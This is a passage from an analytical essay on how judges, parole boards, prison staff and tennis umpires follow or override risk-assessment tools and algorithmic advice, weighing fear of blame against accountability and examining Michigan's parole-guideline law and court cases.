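Albright tested whether a recommendation influences judges by shielding them, so that a failed release does a judge less harm if she followed it, or simply by telling them the risk level. If it only told them the risk level, judges who already knew the level should not have changed their decisions. But they set money bail less often for the people the recommendation covered.

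This counts against the simpler explanation, but Albright's test does not rule out that the recommendation changed the judge's prediction. A judge who heard the word "moderate" learned only that the defendant was riskier than some and safer than others. The recommendation may have led her to think that moderate-risk defendants were less likely to fail than she had supposed.

The test also does not show that judges were responding to the risk of blame. One of Albright's checks does not fit that explanation very well. She looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had a score of zero, for whom judges learned nothing new from the label "low risk". Their chance of avoiding money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. First-time defendants on minor charges seldom end up in the news, so judges needed little protection from blame. The result fits better with the earlier suggestion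 that judges were doing what the state wanted.

Albright's descriptions of the mechanism vary. In her March 2024 draft, she proposed that recommendations give judges "reputational cover", and in the April 2025 draft she refers to reduced liability. Her abstract on the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's website refers only to "the cost of certain decisions". That wording fits the evidence best, because what judges are avoiding could be either blame or the discomfort of going against the law.

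Her direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. In New York City, judges reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man freed on low bail killed someone, and critics complained that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. In these examples, officials cited a rule to avoid blame and critics cited a score to assign it, but the examples don't show how often either happens. The Kentucky evidence therefore only suggests that recommendations influence judges by protecting them from blame. A stronger test would be whether the recommendation had more effect in cases of violence, where a failed release would attract more attention.

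### Virginia's sentences and Dane County's bail hearings

Virginia gave judges risk assessments at sentencing to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to the American Constitution Society's brief, the tools in Virginia and Kentucky recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, yet incarceration hardly changed. Many judges must have kept locking up people for whom the tool recommended something milder. Colorado's parole board usually departs from its matrix in the same direction. But as Colorado's figures also showed, a total can stay stable because changes cancel out. Judges might have spared some low-risk people prison and given longer sentences to some high-risk ones.

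Officials may also respond to a score differently depending on a person's age or social position, and Albright cites research by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, among others, on this point. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises their risk scores, but a judge may see it as a reason for mercy. A judge who spares a high-scoring 19-year-old for that reason may still agree with the prediction.

The randomised trial in Dane County, described earlier, has the cleanest design of these studies and found no significant improvement in judges' decisions. Elsewhere the tool was usually more lenient than the officials, but in Dane County it recommended cash bail too often. Judges who followed it more closely would have been harsher and, judging by the trial, less accurate.

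### Leniency, severity and the cut-off

Whether a tool makes officials more lenient or more severe depends largely on where its designers set the cut-off compared with what officials already do. Kentucky's legislature set its cut-off far above existing practice, and judges moved partway towards it. Albright describes two studies in which recommendations had effects in other directions. In the first, David Hausman found that US immigration authorities halved the share of detainees they released after their risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so he could not separate the effects of the two changes.

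The other study, by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, looked at cases in which someone had added up a defendant's sentencing guideline score wrongly, so the judge received a recommendation that was too high or too low. Sentences shifted with the mistakes. Because the mistakes add no information about the defendant, this is unusually direct evidence that officials respond to the recommendation itself. They can therefore carry a tool's errors into their decisions, in either direction.

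A forecast without a recommendation leaves the official to choose the cut-off. In Pennsylvania, the parole board's release rate fell slightly when it had the forecasts, most clearly in cases where violence was forecast. This pattern may reflect the board's own cut-off as much as the tool.

The studies provide less evidence about how long such effects last. Berk's data on the board's decisions cover only the six months when staff were introducing the forecasts, and Albright follows Kentucky's judges for about two years after the law. Colorado's parole records run longer, and they suggest that short studies can mislead. Board members' rate of cautious overrides more than doubled in the three years after fiscal 2020, although data ending that year could easily have suggested that they had learned to accept lenient advice.

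## Accountability as a predictor of rubber-stamping or resistance

Colorado's parole board members reject nearly half of the recommendations to release, while prison staff in Catalonia reportedly change few of their risk tool's ratings. Fear of blame could explain both. If so, people follow an algorithm when following it protects them, and otherwise override it in the direction where nobody will blame them for a mistake. The same motive could lead to rubber-stamping (approving an algorithm's output without independent scrutiny) or to frequent overrides, depending on which decisions attract blame.

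The hypothesis is too easy to confirm if nobody says beforehand where the blame lies. When an official follows the advice, a researcher can say that it shielded her, and when she rejects it, that the shield was too weak. A fair test starts by establishing who blames her for which error, and whether following the advice reduces that blame. Any of these results would then count against the hypothesis:

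- She overrides mostly towards the error that others blame her for.
- People lean just as heavily one way when nobody can blame them.
- The blame changes and their decisions stay the same.

A test also needs counts of both kinds of error to distinguish care from defensiveness. If accountability, the expectation of having to answer to someone for a decision, makes people more careful, they should make fewer errors of both kinds. Defensive people only move their threshold, so they make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

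### Known and unknown audiences

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychological research on when accountability reduces biases in judgment, worsens them or has no effect. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In the unusual forms that do, people know before they decide that they will have to answer to someone. They respect that audience but don't know its views, and they are under no pressure to justify what they said or did earlier. Someone who doesn't know what her boss thinks can't save effort by agreeing, so she has to think of the objections a critic might raise.

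The effect of accountability also depends on whether the audience judges how people decided or how things turned out. Tetlock and Mellers discuss this choice for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Judging outcomes can punish analysts for bad luck and encourage them to stay close to the consensus, in the belief that they can't all be fired. Judging the process can lead them to spend their effort on looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers don't say which is better, and think some mixture may work best. They also cite experiments in which accountability made people more averse to risk, or more easily distracted by facts that predict little. The weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were similarly distracted when they detained people for having no telephone, although nobody has shown that accountability caused this.

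Parole boards work under nearly the opposite of the helpful conditions. Members have a good idea of what the governor will think if someone they release kills a person. The public judges them by the outcome, and they face hard questions only after a crime. Tetlock's account suggests that this would produce defensiveness rather than better thinking. *Do the Right Thing* found something similar among experienced staff from several advertising agencies. In a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability sometimes led them to stress whatever would be acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

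Tetlock and Mellers also warn that pressure may shift people's decision thresholds without improving their judgment. For example, holding an analyst accountable for missing a country that is spreading nuclear weapons may only make her raise more false alarms. Likewise, a parole board that refuses more people after a scandal may have fewer failed releases only because it releases fewer people.

### Students and pilots with automated aids

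People also over-rely on machines when they have no reputation to protect. In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail but that their other instruments were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

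The students underrated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still rubber-stamped it, and because they had no scandal to fear, inattention explains this better than self-protection does. The aid was still useful, because students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) gave simulated flights to students and commercial pilots. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But feeling accountable may not have caused the checking, since conscientious people may be more likely to do both. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance,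 so telling people that they are responsible may not stop them from rubber-stamping.

Imposed accountability did seem to work in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In this experiment, 52 students tried to identify friends and enemies in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. Accountability may have led to more care because shooting a friend and missing an enemy are both serious failures, so neither was a safe choice when unsure. The experiment did not test this explanation.

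These results bear more on whether accountability makes people careful than on whether they use advice as an excuse. Real pilots gain little from being able to blame the computer, because they are on board the aircraft when they follow a wrong instruction. A bail judge who follows a wrong recommendation is not in physical danger from the mistake, and being able to point to the recommendation may save her job.

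### Tennis umpires under public review

Professional tennis has much better data on errors than parole does. Hawk-Eye, a camera system, reconstructs where a ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an umpire's call, and a screen in the stadium showed the crowd whether the umpire had been wrong. The umpires made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's reconstruction, so they were deciding under the threat of correction rather than responding to advice.

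Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's matches played without this review with 589 played with it. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye was already recording bounces before players could challenge calls, and it later recorded them whether or not anyone challenged. The researchers could therefore find nearly all the mistakes, including those nobody complained about.

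Reversing a wrong "in" call usually settles the point, but a wrong "out" call cuts short a rally that should have continued. The chair umpire then has to either give one player the point or make both play it again, and the players may dispute that ruling too. An umpire who wants to avoid an argument should therefore call more close balls in.

Umpires called more close balls in. For balls that landed within 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed within 20 mm inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points. Umpires also leaned toward the opposite call on later close balls in a match after one of their calls was publicly reversed, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call.

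This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it has two weaknesses. The first concerns what umpires were trying to avoid. Review corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls within 100 mm of the line and only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. An umpire who only wanted to avoid public correction would therefore have had reason to call more balls out. The hypothesis holds only if a reversed "out" call hurts an umpire considerably more than a reversed "in" call. Almog and colleagues give a plausible reason to think so, but they did not measure how much blame each mistake brought.

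The other weakness is that umpires may have been learning. The study's averages imply that before review, umpires wrongly called "out" on roughly 40% of balls that landed just inside the line and "in" on 25% of balls that landed just outside. Under review, the two rates were about 36% and 34%. An honest umpire who learned she was calling too many good balls out would have changed in the same direction. Almog and colleagues say they cannot separate learning, embarrassment and the wish to avoid a disputed ruling.

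They also had to compare mostly earlier tournaments with later ones. When they compared only events they had observed both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and could have been due to chance.

Umpires did not become careless once a machine could correct them. Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 points lower under review, a difference that chance could explain. But errors rose by 7.3 points on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line. On slower shots within 100 mm, errors fell by 2.3 points, perhaps because umpires had time to benefit from paying closer attention. Almog and colleagues cite similar evidence from two 2026 studies of baseball's new system for challenging ball and strike calls. One found that uneven pressure from challenges shifted umpires' thresholds during games, while the other found only brief adjustments after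 umpires were overruled.

A player hurt by either kind of umpiring mistake is on the court and can challenge it at once. If umpires improved by learning about both kinds of mistake, parole board members could not improve the same way, because they get no such feedback when they refuse parole needlessly.

### When following the machine looks bad

Tennis crowds accept Hawk-Eye's calls, but in other jobs an audience may think less of someone for relying on a machine. A later revision of the tennis paper describes two sets of experiments that David Almog reported in 2025. In one, people disregarded AI recommendations because they cared how others saw them, even though others' opinions did not affect their pay. In the other, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

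Here observation led people to resist the algorithm, whereas Albright's theory is that a recommendation gave Kentucky's bail judges cover. The hypothesis can accommodate both if researchers find out what the audience thinks of the algorithm. A recommendation that the legislature wrote into law may be a good excuse for a judge, while a worker may fear that a tool makes him look replaceable. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, raise a related problem for managers. Accountability often makes people try harder, but trying to anticipate what a third party wants can make their decisions worse.

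Legal liability probably adds to the pressure on doctors to accept an AI tool's warnings more readily than its reassurances. If a radiologist dismisses a warning about a tumour that turns out to be real, the patient's lawyer could use the warning against her, whereas needless tests seldom lead to lawsuits. A 2022 study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu fits the general lean towards caution. According to Almog and colleagues, it found that less skilled radiologists were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients, because missing a real case was the more serious error. The study was not about AI advice, and it does not show what liability adds, since a radiologist may fear for the patient as much as for herself.

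People evidently overrule better forecasts even when they have no blame to fear, though fear of blame might determine which way an official leans. In Ben Green and Yiling Chen's laboratory study, mentioned earlier, participants saw an algorithm's advice but predicted much worse than the algorithm did. They must often have departed from the advice, since following it every time would have made them equally accurate. No voter or newspaper was going to punish them for a wrong prediction.

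### RisCanvi in Catalonia's prisons

Catalonia's prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026) describe how it works in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. It combines 20 fixed facts about a prisoner, such as the age when his criminal activity began, with 23 that can change, such as his education, and rates his risk as low, medium or high. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff use this rating in their evaluations, which judges consider when prisoners ask for parole.

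Staff reportedly change few ratings, and self-protection may be only part of the reason for this apparent rubber-stamping. A psychologist who lowers a high rating can't point to the tool's rating in her defence if the prisoner reoffends, as she could if she had accepted a low one. But raising a rating should be at least as safe for her as leaving it alone. If staff mainly feared blame for failed releases, one would expect them to raise ratings fairly often, unless the tool's rating already gave them all the protection they needed or raising it had drawbacks of its own.

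The tool's known faults make the low override rate more puzzling. According to Singh and Castillo, an external audit found that the tool had a high false negative rate, meaning it missed many people who went on to reoffend. Its rate of false alarms also differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. Staff who could recognise these errors would have had many ratings to change, whether to protect themselves or to make better predictions.

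Other explanations are at least as good. Prisoners are supposed to have a RisCanvi evaluation every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps in most records, which suggests that staff may be short of time. A psychologist with too many evaluations may accept a rating because she lacks the time to question it. She may also feel less responsible for the outcome because judges make the parole decision. And if she supplies some of the changeable facts herself, she can influence the rating before the tool calculates it, as Colorado's board members can with their own instrument.

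Catalonia could find out whether the changes staff do make are useful. Singh and Castillo determined the outcomes of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, counting a return to prison under a new sentence within five years as reoffending. Comparing those outcomes with a record of which ratings staff raised or lowered would show whether they were correcting errors. It would also show whether they leaned towards caution, which can't be determined from the overall rate of changes.

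### Workload, skill and distrust

Workload might explain why Catalan staff leave risk ratings unchanged, but it cannot easily explain why Colorado's parole board rejects nearly half of the recommendations to release. Board members must record a reason whenever they depart from a recommendation, so agreeing saves time. A busy member should therefore accept most recommendations, whether they are for or against release.

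General distrust of the instrument does not fit the Colorado pattern either. Members who thought it worthless would have no reason to follow about nine in ten of its recommendations to defer. They may distrust it only when it recommends release, perhaps because they fear blame or believe it misses dangerous people. Distrust also does not always lead people to resist an aid, since Skitka's students underrated theirs and still followed its mistakes.

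Skill may affect how strongly people favour the safe error. The shift in tennis seemed weaker from the quarterfinals on, where organisers tend to assign better umpires, but Almog and colleagues did not formally test the difference. Together with the radiology study, this suggests that people who can tell close cases apart have less need to default to the safe error.

The table applies the hypothesis to these settings and some from earlier sections. Researchers seldom measured blame directly, so the second column is partly inferred from the job. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study and the Quebec staff fit worst, because both leaned towards leniency. The hypothesis could still hold if they also faced blame for being too strict, and one judge in Esthappan's interviews did fear accusations of racism. But without independent evidence of such blame, the hypothesis could be made to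 fit any result.

| Setting | Whom others blame, and for what | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado parole | Board members, for failed releases | Mostly cautious overrides | Mostly cautious in fiscal 2023, but mostly lenient in fiscal 2020 |
| Alabama parole after the 2018 killings | Board members, for failed releases | More refusals | The grant rate fell sharply, but the board's membership also changed |
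| Kentucky bail after the 2011 law | Judges, for failed releases, unless the recommendation gives them cover | More lenient decisions where the law recommends them | Release without money bail rose, even in minor cases that carried little risk of blame |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Judges, for failed releases | Mostly cautious overrides | Mostly lenient overrides |
| US federal probation | Officers, for crimes by people they rated too low | Mostly raised categories | Almost all overrides raised the category, many of them under a policy on sex offences |
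| Risk ratings in Quebec | Staff, for crimes by people they rated too low | Mostly raised categories | Staff lowered more categories than they raised |
| Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County | Staff, for dismissing a call about a child who is later hurt | Investigations even when scores are low | Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores than right ones, which suggests attention to the facts |
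| RisCanvi in Catalonia | Staff, for rating a future reoffender too low | Raised ratings, or few changes if the tool gives enough cover | Reportedly few changes |
| Tennis with Hawk-Eye review | Umpires, probably most for wrong "out" calls | More "in" calls | More wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls, which learning could also explain |
| Students in Skitka's flying task | Nobody outside the laboratory | No strong lean towards following the aid | Students followed about four of six wrong instructions |
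| Workers whose AI use an evaluator can see | Workers, for seeming to depend on AI | Less use of AI | Workers used it less and performed worse |

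## Rules that require reasons or presume release

Officials who fear blame for releases might refuse fewer people if refusing were harder. A legislature can make it harder by requiring the board to write down why it departed from the score. It can also presume release, so that the board must establish one of a few permitted reasons before it refuses to release an eligible prisoner. Either rule works only if someone can reject a bad reason. Michigan has tried both rules, but its prisoners have almost no way to challenge a refusal in court.

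### Written reasons

Colorado's parole board members must record a reason for every override, and they still reject nearly half of the release recommendations. They risk little by recording a weak reason, because the state's supreme court held in 1980 that judges may make the board carry out its statutory duties but may not review the merits of a refusal.

In the earlier model, the official's penalty is 9 for a failed release and 1 for a needless refusal. If having to write a reason adds a flat penalty *f* when she refuses against advice to release, her threshold becomes (1 + *f*) / 10. To raise it to 33%, the threshold that counted everyone's losses, *f* would have to be about 2.3, more than twice her penalty for a needless refusal. Typing a sentence she has used many times before is a far smaller burden, but having to defend her reason before a judge might be enough.

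New York's parole board has a more specific duty. It receives scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that rates each prisoner on several scales. Under a rule in force since September 2017, if the board denies parole and departs from those scores, it must name the scale it rejects and give a reason specific to that prisoner. Prisoners can sue, and some trial judges have ordered new hearings because the board denied parole to people with low risk scores without explaining why. But a prisoner who wins usually gets only another hearing, and the board may deny parole again.

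The New York rule also leaves a large gap, because it covers only disagreements about risk. State law lets a panel refuse parole on the ground that release would make the crime seem less serious, and a panel that does so can accept every low score and claim that it has departed from none of them. Limiting the rule to risk makes sense if the legislature wants the board to punish, but it also lets a member who privately distrusts a low score cite the crime instead of explaining her doubts.

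Under the Parole Board's guidance in England and Wales, panels should explain their reasons when their view of risk differs from a professional's assessment. In *R (Wells) v Parole Board* (2019), the High Court held that a panel needs to give fuller reasons when it rejects expert evidence, and that its conclusion must follow from those reasons. Since 2019, both the prisoner and the justice secretary have been able to ask the board to reconsider many of its decisions, so badly reasoned refusals and releases can be challenged in much the same way.

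A board can get around any of these duties by using stock phrases. The Virginia Parole Board's list of its most common reasons for refusal in 2023 includes that release would diminish the seriousness of the crime and that the offence was serious. These statements may well be true, but they would also be true of many people whom a board releases, so they don't explain why it refused a particular prisoner. A useful reason would distinguish the prisoner from others with the same score and a similar crime.

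### Michigan's score and the 1992 standard

In 1992 Michigan's legislature told the corrections department to write parole guidelines. The guidelines give each prisoner a score based on factors such as criminal record, current offence, conduct in prison, mental health and age. A score of +3 or more means a "high probability of parole", a score from −12 to +2 means an average probability, and a score of −13 or less means a low probability, according to the State Appellate Defender Office's *Navigating Through the Appeal of A Parole Decision*. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2024) said the guidelines aim to make decisions more objective and uniform, with less room for improper considerations such as race.

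A high score is close to an instruction to release. Under an older Michigan Department of Corrections directive, the board could parole a high scorer without an interview unless the crime was a sex offence or involved a death. It could deny parole to a high scorer, or grant it to a low scorer, only after an interview and for "substantial and compelling" reasons stated in writing.

Sources differ on how safe a high scorer is. *Why the Legislature Must Define “Substantial and Compelling Reasons” for Parole Denials*, by the advocacy group Citizens Alliance on Prisons and Public Spending, puts the risk of an assaultive offence at no more than 5%. The Michigan Legislature's *Objective, Evidence-Based Parole* (2018), a staff analysis of a bill, puts the chance of reoffending within five years at less than 5%, which is a stronger claim because it covers every kind of crime. At a 5% risk, the earlier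 threshold formula justifies refusal only if a wrongful release is more than 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Some people would accept that ratio for a violent assault, but few would for a theft.

Other assessments can also conflict with the score. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) describes a prisoner named Miller who scored exactly +3 in January 2021, five months after a sexual offender assessment had rated him a moderate risk. A board member would have had reason to hesitate over such a case.

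The legislature did not define "substantial and compelling". Michigan's courts had read the same words strictly in sentencing cases. A reason had to be objective and verifiable, had to grab the judge's attention "keenly or irresistibly", and could exist only in exceptional cases. According to the Citizens Alliance, parole board members, by contrast, often wrote that a prisoner lacked empathy, insight or remorse. The group counted about 1,900 high scorers still in prison in 2015 after finishing their minimum sentences. Its successor, Safe and Just Michigan, complained in *Objective Parole Reform for Low-Risk Offenders* (2018) that refusals often seemed to depend on how an individual member reacted to the prisoner. Both groups' documents are campaign material, and the 1,900 may include people whom the board held for good reasons.

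The board refused parole, for example, to Brian Todd, who had pleaded no contest to sexually assaulting his five-year-old stepdaughter and whose score in 2008 was +11. It found that he had expressed no empathy or remorse and needed more insight to reduce his risk. A COMPAS report the next year rated his risk of both violence and reoffending as low, according to *In re Parole of Brian Lee Todd*.

Reasons like these would probably have failed the test for sentencing. But the courts have allowed the board to consider subjective factors under the 1992 parole law, so lack of remorse can be a lawful reason. Still, a reason the board gives routinely does not seem to be one that exists only in exceptional cases. Few cases that might have settled this point reached the higher courts, because in 1998 prisoners lost the right to appeal parole refusals.

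### Eleven permitted reasons

A 2018 act replaced the open-ended standard for some prisoners. Under the Michigan Legislature's current *Corrections Code of 1953*, the board may deny parole to a high scorer covered by the act only for "substantial and compelling objective reasons", and only on one of eleven grounds. The table groups similar grounds.

| Permitted ground | What it adds to the score |
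|---|---|
| A threat to harm someone after release | New information about risk |
| Ongoing behaviour in prison, such as major misconduct, that suggests a substantial risk | Partly repeats the score |
| Other conduct since sentencing that shows a high risk | New information, because the score must not already include it |
| A psychological evaluation in the past three years that found a high risk | Another forecast |
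| Refusing a required programme, or not finishing one that is unavailable outside when the risk is unmanageable without it | Partly repeats the score |
| A parole plan that does not deal with the prisoner's risks and needs | Information about life after release |
| Being a suspect in an active case, or having a pending felony charge or another jurisdiction's detainer request | Unproven information about risk, or a practical obstacle |
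| Verified evidence of substantial harm to a victim that nobody could have considered at sentencing | An aim other than prediction |
| A legal bar to release | Nothing about risk |

Most of the grounds for refusal concern risk. They do not include the seriousness of the original crime, a victim's objection or a lack of remorse. For these prisoners, the legislature came close to allowing refusals only to correct errors. It also expressly ruled out counting the same conduct twice, though only in the ground on other conduct since sentencing.

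Subjective judgements can still affect decisions through the grounds that depend on opinion. If a psychologist treats a lack of insight as a sign of danger and reports a high risk, the board can cite the evaluation. A member can also find a parole plan inadequate because she distrusts the prisoner, but she must then explain in detail what is wrong with it so that he can fix it before the next review. A problem with his housing, for example, is much easier for him to fix than a finding that he lacks empathy.

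As introduced, Michigan Legislature's *House Bill 5377* (2018) would have barred refusals for lack of insight, insufficient remorse or an inadequate parole plan. The final act has no such ban and makes an inadequate plan one of the permitted grounds for refusal. The attorney general's department registered its opposition in April 2018, but Roth (2018) reported that Attorney General Bill Schuette supported the bill by the end of May. The changes may have persuaded him, though he explained his support in general terms, calling the United States "a country of second chances". The prosecutors' association and the corrections department stayed neutral.

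Michigan politicians avoided calling the act presumptive parole, the name they had used for a 2015 bill that would have presumed high scorers not to be a menace to society. That bill passed the House but not the Senate. The 2018 bill instead specified that nobody is entitled to parole. In practice, the act still works as a presumption of release for the prisoners it covers, because the board needs a permitted reason to refuse them.

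But the act covers only people whose controlling offence, usually the one with the longest sentence, took place on or after December 12, 2018. It does not apply to life sentences, and its list does not protect people with average or low scores. Suppose two men both score +11, but one committed his crime on December 11, 2018 and the other on December 12. The board can refuse the first for lacking insight but needs one of the eleven grounds to refuse the second. The act will also take decades to reach many of the people a board might most want to punish. Someone who receives a 20-year minimum for a covered crime will not become eligible before late 2038.

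The Michigan Legislature's analysis includes the argument that the new parole rules should cover everyone because they would not change anyone's sentence or earliest release date, and all these prisoners could already get parole at any time after their minimum sentence. The legislature kept the limit on who was covered, which also delayed the savings that supporters expected from a smaller prison population.

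### Counting the refusals

By March 1 each year, the corrections department must tell two legislative committees how many high scorers the board paroled and how many it refused on each of the eleven grounds. It must also break down the refused high scorers by type of crime and report how long prisoners covered by the act have been held past their minimum sentences. A legislator could see from these figures whether the board refused parole mostly for threats and misconduct or for inadequate parole plans. The law doesn't require the department to publish the counts, and they are hard to find online.

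Even the full reports would not be enough to measure override asymmetry. They would show the cautious overrides but omit the lenient ones, because they don't have to include the number of low scorers the board released.

The counts would not show the act's effect very well either. The refusals by ground cover only people to whom the list applies, while the number of paroles covers all high scorers, including those who committed their crimes before the act. A refusal rate calculated from these numbers would be too low. If the department reported both numbers separately for crimes committed before and after December 12, 2018, researchers could compare the two groups. This would be a much better test than comparing one year with another, because the same board would be deciding both groups' cases at about the same time under different rules.

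A separate section of the Corrections Code requires the department to report quarterly on people who have passed their earliest release date without getting parole. The report must count refusals by reason, including the nature and circumstances of the crime, so it could at least show how often the board still gives a reason that the 2018 list leaves out.

### Appeals against releases only

In Michigan, the county prosecutor or the victim may appeal a grant of parole to a circuit court with the judge's permission. A prisoner who is refused parole can go to court only in narrow circumstances, such as a habeas corpus claim that his imprisonment is unlawful, according to Michigan Courts' *Appeals From and Objections to Parole Board Decisions*.

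This arrangement would make final decisions stricter even if the judges were always right. Suppose the board grants parole to 100 people and refuses 100, and is wrong about ten in each group. A court that hears only appeals against grants can correct the ten wrongful grants but not the ten wrongful refusals, so the number released falls from 100 to 90. If prisoners could also appeal, the court would correct both sets of mistakes and 100 people would be released.

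One-sided appeals may also affect the board's own decisions. With the same penalties of 9 and 1, and no penalty for writing reasons, an official's threshold is 10%. If appeals add an average penalty of 0.5 to each grant, the threshold falls to 5%. If they also add 0.5 to each refusal, it returns to 10%. These numbers are illustrative, and Michigan's board has sometimes shown no sign of yielding to this pressure.

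### Richard McBrayer's four grants of parole

In 1994 Richard McBrayer pleaded guilty to two counts of sexually assaulting his stepdaughter, whom he had abused when she was between 12 and 14, and was sentenced to 20 to 40 years. She suffered lasting physical and psychological harm and feared that he would come after her. The Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Parole of McBrayer* (2023) describes what happened after he became eligible for parole in January 2010.

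The board refused McBrayer parole once, then granted it in 2011 on condition that he finish a residential programme for sex offenders. A circuit court reversed the grant, and neither he nor the board appealed. The board refused him again in 2014 and granted parole in 2015. The victim appealed, the circuit court reversed the board, and the Court of Appeals agreed. The board granted parole again in 2018, and both courts overturned that grant. McBrayer lived outside prison while appeals were pending and went back after losing them.

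In November 2020 the board granted him parole a fourth time. His score was +11, and he had spent 27 years with no major misconduct, finished treatment, and completed his earlier time on parole without a violation. The circuit court again reversed the grant because it saw no improvement since the last review. That standard is hard to meet with a clean record, because the crime cannot change and there is little misconduct left to correct. Another circuit court gave a similar reason when it reversed Miller's first grant.

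The Court of Appeals upheld the reversal by two votes to one. It found substantial and compelling reasons to refuse parole, including the cruelty of the crimes, the harm to the victim, doubts about his rehabilitation and a plan that placed him near her. In July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously restored the grant. It held that the lower court had stopped halfway through the analysis. A judge should ask two questions about the release of a high scorer:

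1. Are there substantial and compelling reasons to refuse? If there are none, the board must follow the score.
2. If there are such reasons, was releasing him anyway outside the range of reasonable and principled outcomes? Only then may the judge reverse the board.

The second question matters because, under the law, the board "may" depart from the guidelines, so the facts in a case like McBrayer's can justify a refusal without requiring one. The newer law narrows the grounds for refusal, but the court said judges must still defer to the board.

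The board does not have to explain why it followed a high score, but the court left judges one way to question a grant of parole. They may search the record for reasons to refuse that the board never mentioned. Otherwise the board could avoid review by ignoring facts that weigh against release.

McBrayer's case reverses the roles seen in Colorado, because the board agreed with the score and the judges repeatedly made the cautious override. Fear of blame does not explain the board's persistence, since it granted parole four times and joined him in defending the last grant in court. His time outside also partly addresses the selective labels problem, because it shows how someone behaved after a court had decided that the board should not have released him. He had no recorded violations, although the victim believed she once saw him in his car near her home. One case cannot show how others in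 his position would behave.

McBrayer had to leave prison by July 2026 whatever the courts decided. The court noted that a parole officer would supervise him until then if he were paroled, whereas refusing parole would mean releasing him later with no supervision.

Earlier boards had also won such cases. In 2011, the Michigan Court of Appeals reinstated a parole grant because a circuit court had substituted its own judgment for the board's (*In re Parole of Elias*). That ruling did not prevent the reversals in McBrayer's case, partly because each judge could describe the board's decision as an abuse of discretion.

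An appeal can keep someone in prison even without a final ruling. Floyd Jarvi, who pleaded no contest in 1994 to kidnapping and sexual assault, won parole in 2022. Attorney General Dana Nessel appealed on the victim's behalf, and the board reversed itself. The board granted parole again in January 2026, and Nessel objected that Jarvi lacked remorse and had not taken full accountability (Rajkovic, 2026, *AG Nessel to Appeal Floyd Jarvi Parole Decision*). A judge then stayed the release while the court considered her appeal (Rajkovic, 2026, *MI AG*). Nessel also secured a stay in a Saginaw case (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2026, *AG Nessel Secures Stay of Parole for Saginaw Sexual Offender*). Jarvi's crimes predate the 2018 act, so Nessel can still argue lack of remorse in his case.

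### Presumptions in other states

Under a 2012 Hawaii law, prisoners assessed as low risk get parole after their minimum term unless an exception applies, such as serious misconduct or a pending felony charge. But the paroling authority sets the minimum terms itself, so members who disliked this presumption could delay its effect by setting longer terms.

Release under Mississippi's 2014 law depends on what the prisoner has done rather than on a score. Eligible people who complete their case plans and avoid serious violations can be paroled without a hearing, but a victim can ask for one. Later amendments require hearings for violent crimes. A prisoner can more easily tell what he must do under this law than under Michigan's rule, though completing a plan does not prove that he is safe.

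New Jersey comes closest to the two-sided review that Michigan lacks. Its board must release people when they become eligible unless the evidence meets a statutory test for refusal. Prisoners can appeal a refusal, while those in Michigan have no ordinary appeal. In *Acoli v. New Jersey State Parole Board* (2022), the state supreme court ordered the release of an 85-year-old man whom the board had repeatedly refused. He was serving a sentence for killing a state trooper in 1973. For offences that old, the test is whether the prisoner is substantially likely to commit another crime, and the court found too little evidence that he was.

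In 2021, Vermont introduced presumptive parole for people who have served their minimum terms, except those convicted of certain serious crimes. Excluding them makes such a law easier to pass, but it also leaves the board full discretion in the cases where anger and fear of blame are likely to be strongest.

### What happened to grant rates

Michigan's parole grant rate was 68% in 1990 and below 40% by 2000, according to the Michigan Legislature's analysis. The duty to give substantial and compelling reasons dates from 1992 and did not prevent this large fall. But political appointees replaced corrections professionals on the board in the same year, according to Citizens Alliance on Prisons and Public Spending's *The high cost of denying parole* (2003), and the rate might have fallen further without the duty. The Citizens Alliance reported that by the early 2000s, more than 11,000 prisoners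 who had been refused parole were past their earliest release dates. The group attributed about half of the longest delays to poor conduct in prison and most of the rest to the crime.

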